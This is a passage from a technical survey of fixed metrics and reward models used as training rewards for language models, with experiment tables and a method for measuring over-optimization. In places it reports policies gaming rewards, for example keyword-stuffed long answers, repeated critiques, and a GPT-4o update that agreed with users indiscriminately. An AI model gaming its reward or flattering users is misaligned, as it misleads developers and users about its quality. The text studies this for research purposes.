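| Reward model, 27B | 77.6% |
| Reward model, 8B | 76.7% |
| BLEU, five references from strong models | 74.2% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| Choosing the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from a 0.5B Qwen model | 60.9% |

Their paper gives two figures for the 27B model's agreement in the same comparison with BLEU: 75.6% in the introduction and 77.6% in the section describing the experiment. The higher figure is more likely to be right because it appears with the detailed results. If so, BLEU trails by 3.4 points instead of 1.4. Each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so even the larger gap is modest.

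The Chatbot Arena pairs were easier to judge than the Reddit summaries in the 2020 experiment, so BLEU's 74.2% here isn't directly comparable to ROUGE's 57.7% there. The Reddit pairs came from a single model, whereas each Chatbot Arena pair comes from two different models, which may differ a lot in ability. Removing the ties also removed many close calls. Even choosing the longer answer worked better on the Chatbot Arena pairs (65.1%, compared with 54.4% on the Reddit summaries).

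The references were also better. The chatbot answers date from 2023 and the references from 2025, so a reference was usually better than both answers, and similarity to it suggested a good answer. In one example, a user asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. Like the reference, the answer with the higher BLEU score contained the two language labels and the figure 6.1 (billion). A metric can detect that kind of success from word overlap alone.

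A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave more than 72% agreement, so going from one good reference to five added at most about two points. BLEU's agreement also tended to be lower when references and answers differed more in length, with a correlation of −0.78 across the reference models. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's.

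With one Claude reference, ROUGE-L and BERTScore agreed with users about as often as BLEU did. On a larger set of 18,219 pairs, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code. It did poorly on math, where two correct expressions can look quite different.

### Training on 5,000 hard prompts

For the training experiment, Chang and colleagues took 50,000 prompts from Tulu 3, a public collection of instructions with reference answers. People wrote 45% of the references, and language models wrote the rest. They had each base model answer all the prompts and kept the 5,000 prompts whose answers had the lowest BLEU scores. They then trained with GRPO for one pass through those prompts, sampling eight answers of up to 512 tokens for each. The reward was either BLEU, the 8B reward model's score or a random number.

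The table gives GPT-4.1-mini's average grades, out of 100, on four sets of test questions. Llama-3.1-8B was too weak to start from directly, so it first learned to imitate the references for all 50,000 prompts.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
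| GRPO, 8B reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitation, one epoch | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitation, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Developer's own tuned version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Training on BLEU produced 89% of the reward model's gain for the 7B model and 61% for the 3B model. For Llama, BLEU did slightly better than the reward model. Training on a random reward did little for the 7B model and harmed the 3B one, which shows that BLEU provided useful information.

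The remaining gap for the 7B model comes entirely from MT-Bench, the smallest test with 80 questions, where the policy trained with the reward model led by 6 points. On the other three tests, the BLEU policy averaged 35.8 and the reward-model policy 35.6. On WildBench's creative tasks, where a single reference might seem most restrictive, the BLEU policy scored 66.7 and the reward-model policy 67.2.

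One epoch of GRPO takes 1,250 steps because of how it groups samples. Imitating the same references for that many steps worked at least as well as training on BLEU, except for a 0.1-point difference with Llama. So BLEU may mostly have taught the Qwen models what they could have learned directly from the references. A base model makes many basic mistakes that almost any measure of resemblance to a proper answer would discourage. For example, when one prompt asked for newspaper headlines about renewable energy, the untrained 7B model produced Python code about fruit baskets, mixed with Korean.

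### Human raters and fact-checking

Grades from a language model could hide reward hacking, so two people also compared answers from the two 7B policies on 120 prompts. The raters were co-authors, but they hadn't set up the task and didn't know which model wrote each answer. One judged the BLEU-trained policy's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases and the other in 52.5%. Chang and colleagues conclude that people found the two policies equally good.

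Those percentages include every tie as a win for BLEU. They imply that the raters preferred the reward-model policy in 96 of their 240 judgments. Both raters had a preference in only 63 of the 120 pairs, so at least 57 judgments were ties and at most 87 were wins for BLEU. BLEU was probably not ahead, but the result still supports rough equality because the reward-model policy's lead of nine or more judgments could be chance in a sample this small.

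The BLEU-trained policy did somewhat better on factual accuracy. The researchers measured this with VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and checks each one against web search results. The score combines precision, the share of claims that are supported, with a measure of whether the answer makes enough supported claims.

| Questions | Score, BLEU | Score, reward model | Precision, BLEU | Precision, reward model |
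|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA (200) | 60.5 | 60.7 | 63.9 | 56.0 |
| LongFact (100) | 89.0 | 87.0 | 84.9 | 81.6 |
| AskHistorians (100) | 54.2 | 50.5 | 49.4 | 45.0 |

Precision was higher with BLEU on all three sets. On FreshQA, whose questions often have short answers, the BLEU-trained policy wrote about half as much (125 tokens on average, compared with 234), which gave it fewer chances to add a doubtful claim. VeriScore doesn't check whether an answer addresses the question, so the higher precision suggests fewer unsupported statements, but not necessarily more correct answers.

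The policies did pick up the odd habit of opening many answers with the same word. The BLEU-trained 3B model began 52% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the version trained on the reward model began 71% with "Sure!". "Certainly!" occurs in under 1% of the references, so the habit can't have come from optimizing BLEU. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency already present in Qwen. This resembles the peakiness effect in translation.

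### Which references and prompts BLEU needs

In smaller runs, Chang and colleagues trained the 7B model on only the 1,000 hardest prompts and varied the reward and the references.

| Reward | References | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Tulu 3 | 45.3 |
| BLEU | five sources together | 44.2 |
| BLEU | o4-mini | 42.9 |
| BLEU | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| BLEU | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
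| BLEU | DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| BLEU | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |
| BERTScore | five sources together | 44.2 |
| BLEU and ROUGE-L (harmonic mean) | five sources together | 41.6 |
| 8B reward model | none | 44.1 |
| BLEU plus reward model | Tulu 3 | 43.9 |

Stronger reference models didn't reliably produce better policies. References from an 8B Llama model worked about as well as those from Claude. The correlation between a reference model's agreement with users and the trained policy's score was 0.34, but with only five reference models, this is weak evidence of a relationship. Combining references from five sources also did no better than using the Tulu 3 references alone, although those may have had an advantage because the researchers used them to choose the hard prompts.

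Gemini's references were the exception, leaving the policy about as good as it was before training. They averaged 670 tokens, but the policy could write at most 512, so BLEU's brevity penalty probably rewarded length more than content. A good reference for BLEU therefore also has to be about as long as a good answer from the policy.

BERTScore did as well as BLEU with the same five references. Adding ROUGE-L to BLEU lowered the average by 2.6 points. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to answer questions about recorded speech, with BLEU, a version of ROUGE or METEOR as the reward. Each reward raised its own metric most, usually at the expense of the others, and BLEU again did better than ROUGE, with the best average of the three rewards. But that average covers only overlap metrics, so people might not have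 preferred the BLEU-trained model.

The researchers combined BLEU with the reward model by putting the two scores on the same scale and averaging them. With a single Claude reference, the combination agreed with users more often than either score alone, but training on it gave 43.9, slightly below the result of training on either one alone. Other developers still mix the two kinds of score. For example, *EAPO* (2026) adds ROUGE-L to a format check, a neural measure of relevance and a language-model judge.

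The choice of prompts mattered more than most of these changes. With 1,000 random prompts instead of the hardest ones, BLEU's result fell from 45.3 to 40.7. With prompts on which the base model already had a high BLEU score, it fell to 33.4, slightly worse than no training. When an answer already overlaps heavily with the reference, further gains in BLEU come mostly from matching its wording more closely. The reward model was less sensitive to prompt selection, and its result on 5,000 prompts was almost the same whether the hard ones were chosen by BLEU (45.9) or by the reward model (45.8).

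### Ordinary prompts and a newer reward model

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, reran the comparison with 10,000 prompts drawn at random from a larger collection instead of selected for difficulty. They used GPT-4o-mini's answers as references and trained with GRPO for one epoch. Their reward model, a newer one from the same series, ranked first on a leading test of reward models in September 2025. The averages below cover five tests of instruction following and three training runs each. They aren't comparable with the earlier averages, which use different tests.

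| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| GRPO, random reward | 11.0 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| GRPO, reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| Imitation, same prompts | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| GRPO, keywords and style | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

Training on BLEU again improved the base models greatly, but it now trailed training on the reward model by 5 to 6 points and imitation by 3 to 5. The random prompts and the better reward model may each explain part of the wider gap. Jiang and colleagues were also promoting a rival to BLEU (the last row), so they had little reason to look for settings that suited BLEU.

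The Llama model had already been tuned to follow instructions, and training on BLEU made it slightly worse overall. Its score rose from 34.3 to 39.6 on Arena-Hard, which a language model judges, but fell from 76.8 to 69.2 on IFEval. A program scores IFEval by checking requirements such as word counts and formatting, so a judge's bias can't explain that loss. Training on the reward model instead raised Arena-Hard more, to 50.7, and left IFEval almost unchanged at 76.0.

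The rival reward is itself a fixed metric. GPT-4o-mini picks out the keywords in each reference, grouped by the points a good answer should cover, and writes small programs that check style, such as length and formatting. With $K^m$ for the sequence of keywords belonging to point *m* out of *M*, the content score is

$$r_c=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{LCS\big(K^m_{\text{reference}},K^m_{\text{output}}\big)}{\max\big(|K^m_{\text{reference}}|,|K^m_{\text{output}}|\big)}$$

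Suppose a reference has three keywords for a point and an output covers all three twice. The longest common subsequence has length 3, but the output's list has 6 entries, so the score is 0.5. An output that covers them once in the right order scores 1.

When Jiang and colleagues replaced this formula with the share of keywords that appear anywhere in the output, the 3B average fell from 31.1 to 17.8. The policy had learned to write very long answers that included as many keywords as possible. This was no better than leaving out the content score altogether, which gave 18.1. Both formulas reward the same keywords from the same references, but only the original beat the reward model. How easily a policy can exploit a fixed metric therefore depends on details of the formula, and BLEU's clipping and use of precision may partly explain why it has held up better than recall-based scores.

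Replacing a reward model with BLEU saves little computing time, because most of the time in reinforcement learning goes into generating answers and updating the policy. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU can score an answer up to 48 times as fast, but in Jiang and colleagues' runs, a whole training step took 122.4 seconds with BLEU and 131.6 with the reward model, a saving of 7%. The larger benefit is not having to collect preferences and train a reward model.

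### Stronger references after imitation

A fixed metric can still be useful when training starts from a tuned model. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) first trained two models that could already follow instructions to imitate DeepSeek-V3's answers to 60,000 instructions. They then sampled five answers per instruction, used a score to pick the best and the worst, and trained on these pairs with DPO.

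The scores came from ROUGE (the average of ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2), BERTScore, a reward model called ArmoRM, and the policy itself, used as a judge with or without access to DeepSeek's answer. AlpacaEval, one of the two tests, corrects for answer length.

| Score used to pick pairs | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
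| None (imitation only) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |
| Judge without reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Judge with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

Optimizing ROUGE improved the two models by 6.4 points on average, and optimizing BERTScore improved them by 7.6, even though both models had just been trained to imitate the same references. Optimizing ArmoRM improved them by 17.5 points on average. With ROUGE, the gain was about 10 points on Arena-Hard but only about 2 on AlpacaEval, so some of its apparent benefit may come from longer answers.

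The judge that saw the reference did as well as ArmoRM, with an average gain of 18.6 points. As in the PrefBERT experiment, the references contained more useful information than word overlap captured. In a separate test on human comparisons, Shi and colleagues found that showing judges a reference from GPT-4o raised their average accuracy from 73.7% to 79.1%.

Reference quality mattered more in this experiment than in Chang and colleagues' runs, mainly at the imitation stage. After imitation, Llama scored 28.7 on AlpacaEval with references from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, compared with 53.9 with DeepSeek's. Training with the reference-guided judge then added 15.7 points with the weaker references, not much less than the 19.2 with DeepSeek's. The final Arena-Hard scores were almost the same (58.3 and 58.7). The researchers didn't repeat the ROUGE and BERTScore runs with the weaker references.

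These results may explain why, in Li and colleagues' experiment with long answers, GPT-4 rated policies trained on ROUGE-L and BERTScore below the models they started from. That experiment also began with tuned models, but its references included casual Reddit comments and answers from an older OpenAI model, which may have been no better than what the policies could already write. A tuned model seems able to learn from a fixed metric if the references are clearly better than its own answers. This explanation is tentative because no experiment has varied the starting model and the references separately.

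### One epoch is one point on the curve

Two rewards can produce equal quality after one epoch and still peak at different times. For example, two of the illustrative proxies from the best-of-N formula of Gao and colleagues have α = 1 and β = 0.4, and α = 0.5 and β = 0.1. At a distance of *d* = 1.67, both have improved quality by 0.56. But quality under the first peaked at *d* = 1.25 and is now falling, while quality under the second will keep rising until *d* = 2.5.

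Chang and colleagues' runs offer a weak hint of such a crossing. With the 1,000 hardest prompts, training on BLEU scored 45.3 and training on the reward model scored 44.1. With 5,000 prompts, and so probably five times as many steps, BLEU's result fell to 44.6 and the reward model's rose to 45.9. We would expect this pattern if BLEU stopped improving the text sooner. But the differences are small, and the extra 4,000 prompts were easier by BLEU's measure, the kind that helped BLEU least. Testing the policy at intervals during one long run would separate the two explanations.

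Other reference-based rewards have also led to declines when training ran longer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to critique answers and rewarded it when its critiques resembled human ones. When the reward measured recall, the model produced far too many critiques, and its benchmark results fell as the reward rose. An F1 reward, which also penalizes surplus critiques, worked for longer. Late in extended training, though, the model began repeating identical critiques, and its similarity reward kept rising while its reward for correct verdicts fell. The researchers then made the similarity check look for repetition first.

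Using a judge instead of word overlap as the reward doesn't remove this risk. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) study policies that learn from a language model grading answers against a checklist. To detect gains that appear only in that grader's scores, they have three strong models from different families judge the results. Using a similar panel throughout a long BLEU run and a matching reward-model run would show which policy's quality peaks first.

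## What does a metric's accuracy say about how hard it can be pushed?

A proxy's accuracy is how often it gives the higher score to the output that people prefer. Accuracy predicts fairly well how much a proxy will improve text under best-of-N. It predicts the results of reinforcement learning less well, and it is little help in predicting when quality will start to fall. Researchers usually measure it once, on a fixed set of ordinary outputs, whereas optimization favors unusual ones.

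### Three properties that can come apart

- Agreement on ordinary outputs is how often a proxy ranks two typical outputs as people do. Benchmarks for reward models mostly measure this.
- Agreement on optimized outputs is the same rate among outputs that already score high because someone optimized for them.
- Peak quality is the best quality that people find at any amount of optimization.

A metric can order most pairs of outputs correctly and still fail when optimized. Suppose a metric ranks outputs perfectly, except that it gives its highest scores to the worst 1% of them. It still orders 98% of random pairs correctly. But N candidates include at least one of these bad outputs with probability $1-0.99^N$, and best-of-N then selects a bad one. That probability is 10% at N = 10, 47% at N = 64 and 92% at N = 256. If we measure quality by rank, the average quality of the selected output peaks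 at about N = 10. With a metric that has 58% accuracy and normally distributed errors, average quality would keep rising as N grows.

BLEURT tracks human ratings of translations better than BLEU does. But training on BLEURT made English–German translation collapse, while training on BLEU changed little and did no visible harm.

A metric's agreement with labelers on optimized outputs also depends on which proxy the outputs were optimized for. ROUGE's agreement with labelers fell to chance on summaries optimized for a reward model rather than ROUGE.

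### Accuracy before optimization and quality after it

Gao and colleagues guessed that two proxies with the same validation loss (prediction error on held-out comparisons) would be equally robust to optimization, even if one was larger and the other had more training data. In their synthetic experiment, they plotted this loss against the gold reward at N = 1,000 and found "some weak evidence" for the idea. Conditions were favorable, because the held-out comparisons covered the starting policy's own outputs and the same gold reward was used to label them and score the results. Results at a single N also can't show whether quality is still rising or has already passed its peak.

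Later studies compared many reward models' accuracy with the results of training with them. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) used reward models in place of people. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) had Chatbot Arena users vote on the trained policies. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) scored the results on standard tests of skills such as math, coding and following instructions.

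| Study | Reward models | Optimization | Correlation of accuracy with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | best-of-N | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | 0.64 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | low |

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data, with a different share of the labels deliberately flipped for each. Every model took a turn as the gold reward while the other nine served as proxies. The outcome was the fraction of the possible improvement that a proxy delivered:

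$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

Here *J* is the average gold reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, π is the policy optimized for the proxy and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimized for the gold reward. Optimizing more accurate proxies generally raised the gold reward more, but the gains could differ widely between proxies of similar accuracy. As N grew, quality hardly fell with one of the gold rewards, but with another it fell for nearly every proxy.

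If a proxy's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, accuracy would settle the matter. Wen and colleagues worked out the relationship numerically, but it also has a simple form. With normally distributed quality and an accuracy of *a*, the real share of any rise in the score is

$$\cos^2(\pi a)$$

That is about 10% at 60% accuracy, 50% at 75% and 90% at 90%. Some best-of-N results didn't fit this curve, so the errors were probably not just independent noise.

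The test pairs most predictive for best-of-N compared a middling response with a poor one, while those most predictive for PPO compared a good response with a middling one, presumably because PPO moves the policy further toward high-scoring text. Agreement on the better responses therefore matters more as optimization gets stronger.

Frick and colleagues provide the evidence most relevant to human judgment. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs that each reward model had selected, then collected 12,190 blind votes. With only nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also tried many measures, which tends to make the best one look stronger than it is. Accuracy in a reward model's weaker prompt categories predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot.

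Scores on RewardBench, an older benchmark, correlated negatively with the votes, but this doesn't necessarily mean that accuracy does harm. Frick and colleagues had picked reward models that already scored high on RewardBench, and a correlation over such a narrow range is unreliable. DPO on a fixed set of pairs may also put less optimization pressure on a reward model than PPO does.

Malik and colleagues did use PPO, and they reported the best version saved during each run, so their result measures peak quality. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on their tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about 60, so better accuracy within that range hardly raised the peak. Some of the highest-scoring reward models didn't help at all, because they came from a different base model than the policy. The researchers conclude that accuracy is necessary for good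 training but not sufficient.

Reward models with similar accuracy can even have opposite effects on a policy. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against each of two reward models with comparable benchmark results. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the other collapsed.

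Benchmarks also differ in how well they predict results. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used GRPO to train policies on 17 reward models. The reward models' accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while their accuracy on the paper's own benchmark explained over 60%. The benchmark proposed in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) had a rank correlation with results of only 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO.

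Reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores as well as their order, which partly explains the weaker link. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of reward model on the same preferences. One wrote out a judgment of two responses, and the other produced a number directly. The first ranked responses much better, but it lost most of that advantage in reinforcement learning when its confidence served as the reward. Using its rankings to set the reward instead raised the policy's AlpacaEval result from 35.8% to 41.3%.

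Razin and colleagues also proved that a reward model whose scores vary enough to train one policy efficiently can give nearly equal scores to another policy's outputs, so no single ranking of reward models is right for every starting policy.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than the most accurate ones. Their evidence is thin because they judged small T5 policies with other reward models, which were only about 70% to 78% accurate, and had no human ratings.

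All of these studies compare learned rewards with one another. They give little basis for using ROUGE's accuracy to predict how far it can be optimized before the text stops improving, because ROUGE makes different kinds of errors from learned rewards.

### Objective mismatch

Lambert and Calandra's *The Alignment Ceiling* calls the underlying problem objective mismatch. The term comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict how its surroundings will respond and uses the predictions to choose actions. Training makes the predictions accurate on average, but they need to be accurate where they affect the agent's choices.

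RLHF has three parts that developers optimize or measure separately: the reward model, the policy and the final evaluation. Lambert and Calandra argue that developers too easily assume that improving one improves the others. A reward model can agree with held-out comparisons and still be a bad target for optimization, and a policy can become less useful as its reward rises. The evaluation may also fail to measure what users care about, and then it won't reveal either problem.

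Reward models typically reach 60% to 75% accuracy on held-out comparisons, and nobody knows how high accuracy could go. Some of the shortfall comes from disagreement among people, which no proxy could predict. An accuracy of 70% might therefore be close to the best possible on one dataset and poor on another.

*The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper, so it explains how the links could fail but doesn't measure how often they do. Later results support its argument more for reinforcement learning than for best-of-N, where accuracy is still quite useful, with a correlation of 0.87.

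Lambert's *Lecture 9* calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" and gives GPT-4o as an example. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model agree with almost anything users told it, then withdrew the update three days later. Offline tests had looked good, and users in a trial had preferred the new version. Only expert testers had noticed that something felt off. Comparisons based on human preferences can also miss a fault if nobody designs them to find it.

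### Learned metrics share each other's errors

Researchers often avoid the cost of human ratings by optimizing one metric and judging the result with another. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested whether this works in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They had the language model Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 translations of each text and used various metrics to select one by either MBR or best-of-N. The baseline was greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word.

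The table gives average automatic scores over 14 translation directions. MetricX-QE is a learned metric that doesn't use a reference.

| Metric used as judge | Greedy | Selected by MetricX-QE | Selected by BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-QE (lower is better) | 1.16 | 0.35 | 1.18 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.90 | 1.61 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 84.4 | 82.2 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 76.8 | 78.3 | 76.8 |
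| COMET22 | 85.2 | 84.4 | 85.2 |
| BLEURT | 77.3 | 75.6 | 77.3 |
| BLEU | 26.4 | 17.6 | 27.1 |

Human raters found the translations selected by MetricX-QE worse overall than the greedy ones, even though the selected translations had clearly better scores on MetricX, XCOMET-XXL and CometKiwi23-XXL. The raters marked errors in translations of 400 texts for each of six language pairs, with the same rater judging every translation of a text. Selecting with other learned metrics generally did no better, and in four cases raters found the selected translations significantly worse than the greedy ones. Selecting by BLEU changed the other scores very little, though nobody rated those translations.

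In one Chinese example, a seller says that an item hasn't shipped yet and will go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. MetricX also scored it better than the correct greedy translation, so using one of these metrics to check the other wouldn't have caught the mistake.

BLEURT and COMET22 did register a decline in the table. But without human ratings, a researcher couldn't have known which judges to believe.

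Every metric agreed poorly with people on the translations they rated, many of which a metric had selected. For English–German, the rank correlation with human scores was 0.065 for MetricX and 0.059 for BLEU, which means that each ordered about 53% of pairs correctly, ignoring ties. For Chinese–English, MetricX kept a clear advantage, at 0.25 compared with 0.10 for BLEU.

Combining metrics helped. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates by several metrics and selected the candidate with the best average rank. People rated the output of the best ensemble significantly above greedy decoding (p < 0.001). That ensemble included BLEU and chrF alongside learned metrics, so fixed metrics may have helped here, as BERTScore did when combined with BLEURT.

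These findings differ from those of the 2021 experiment, in which translators preferred BLEURT's selections to beam search. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that newer models already translate so fluently that selection improves their output less, while the metrics' errors do as much harm as before. Their raters even preferred greedy translations to the human references in all six language pairs. The study shows the bias, but it had only one rater per translation, and it tested only one value of N, so it doesn't show how the bias grows with N.

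*Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) addresses that gap. It reports that larger candidate pools make the overfitting worse and that the same kind of bias appears in summarization. Language models are no safer as judges. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025), selecting translations with either of two such judges improved that judge's scores and lowered the scores from every translation metric.

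### How a biased judge moves the peak

A constant bias would only shift a pressure curve up or down. A bias that grows with N changes its shape. Take the best-of-N formula of Gao and colleagues, in which true quality at distance *d* is $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, and suppose that the judge shares some of the proxy's errors and gives undeserved credit of *cd*. The measured curve is then

$$d\,(\alpha+c-\beta d),\qquad d^*_{\text{measured}}=\frac{\alpha+c}{2\beta}$$

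With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, true quality peaks at about N = 12, with a gain of 0.31. If *c* is 0.5, measured quality peaks at about N = 1,400, with a gain of 1.25. Collecting more automatic scores doesn't help, because the error is systematic.

The size of *c* also differs between proxies. A neural judge probably shares more errors with BLEURT than with BLEU, so it would delay the measured peak more for BLEURT. A judge based on word overlap would delay it more for BLEU. Testing whether one kind of proxy peaks sooner therefore requires human judges.

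### Measuring a pressure curve for a new metric

The following procedure compares a new metric with an existing proxy, using, for example, 400 prompts and N = 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024.

1. **Draw all candidates from the same starting model.** Both proxies should choose from the same pool, so that a difference in the results can't come from the candidates. *EnGRICH* (2026) applies this principle to training, using the same policy, prompts and settings for four reward models and independent evaluators for the results. A pool of 2,048 candidates per prompt means generating about 819,000 outputs. The result also holds only for that starting model, and testing a second one doubles the cost.

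2. **Select by best-of-N over a wide range of N.** A narrow range can miss a late peak or mistake a slow decline for a plateau. KL distance isn't comparable across optimization methods, so both proxies need the same one, and best-of-N has no training settings that could favor either. Scoring is cheap for BLEU and slower for a large reward model. MBR is much slower, which is why Kovacs and colleagues stopped at 128. Frick and colleagues record both the highest quality on the curve and the quality at the largest N, and the gap between the two measures the decline.

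3. **Have people compare the selected outputs blind.** Each comparison sets a selected output against a random one from the starting model, in random order, with the proxy and N hidden. This avoids the errors that automatic judges share with the proxy. The raters shouldn't be the people whose preferences trained a learned reward, because *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that training and evaluation would then tend to fail together. This step costs the most. Detecting a 10-point fall in preference rate between two values of N, with 80% power, takes about 390 judgments at each. That makes 3,900 for two proxies and five values of N above 1, and a 5-point fall would need four times as many.

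4. **Control for length.** Raters and proxies may both favor longer text, which can hide a decline or create an apparent gain. One method is to estimate how preference depends on the difference in length and predict the result for outputs of equal length. Lambert notes that two popular chatbot tests added such corrections after developers had exploited them. The correction needs no extra ratings, but it can remove real quality when longer answers contain more useful information, so researchers should report both curves. The length limit should also be high enough that few outputs break off early.

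5. **Use several references for any metric that needs them.** With a single reference, an early peak may only reflect one writer's choice of words. Running the selection with one reference and again with four shows whether the peak moves. People would have to write 1,600 references for 400 prompts, and the second run needs its own human comparisons. A language model can write references cheaply, but the metric may then reward that model's style.

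The same pool can save some ratings. If *M* candidates are ranked from the lowest score (*i* = 1) to the highest (*i* = *M*), the chance that best-of-N would pick candidate *i* from a random subset is

$$\binom{i-1}{N-1}\Big/\binom{M}{N}$$

The top candidate's rating has weight *N*/*M* in the estimate, so in a pool of *M* = 2,048 it supplies half of the estimate for the prompt at *N* = 1,024 and an eighth at *N* = 256. Gao and colleagues used an estimator of this kind with their gold reward. Points that share ratings aren't independent, so the error bars must account for this.

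Picking the highest point on a noisy curve also overstates peak quality. Researchers can avoid this by using half of the prompts to locate the peak and the other half to measure its height, though this widens the error bars.

Best-of-N can't reveal faults that appear only when training changes how a policy writes. If developers intend to train on the metric, they also need to train a policy on each proxy and have people rate several versions saved during training. Those ratings would show whether the proxy that peaks later under best-of-N also peaks later in training.
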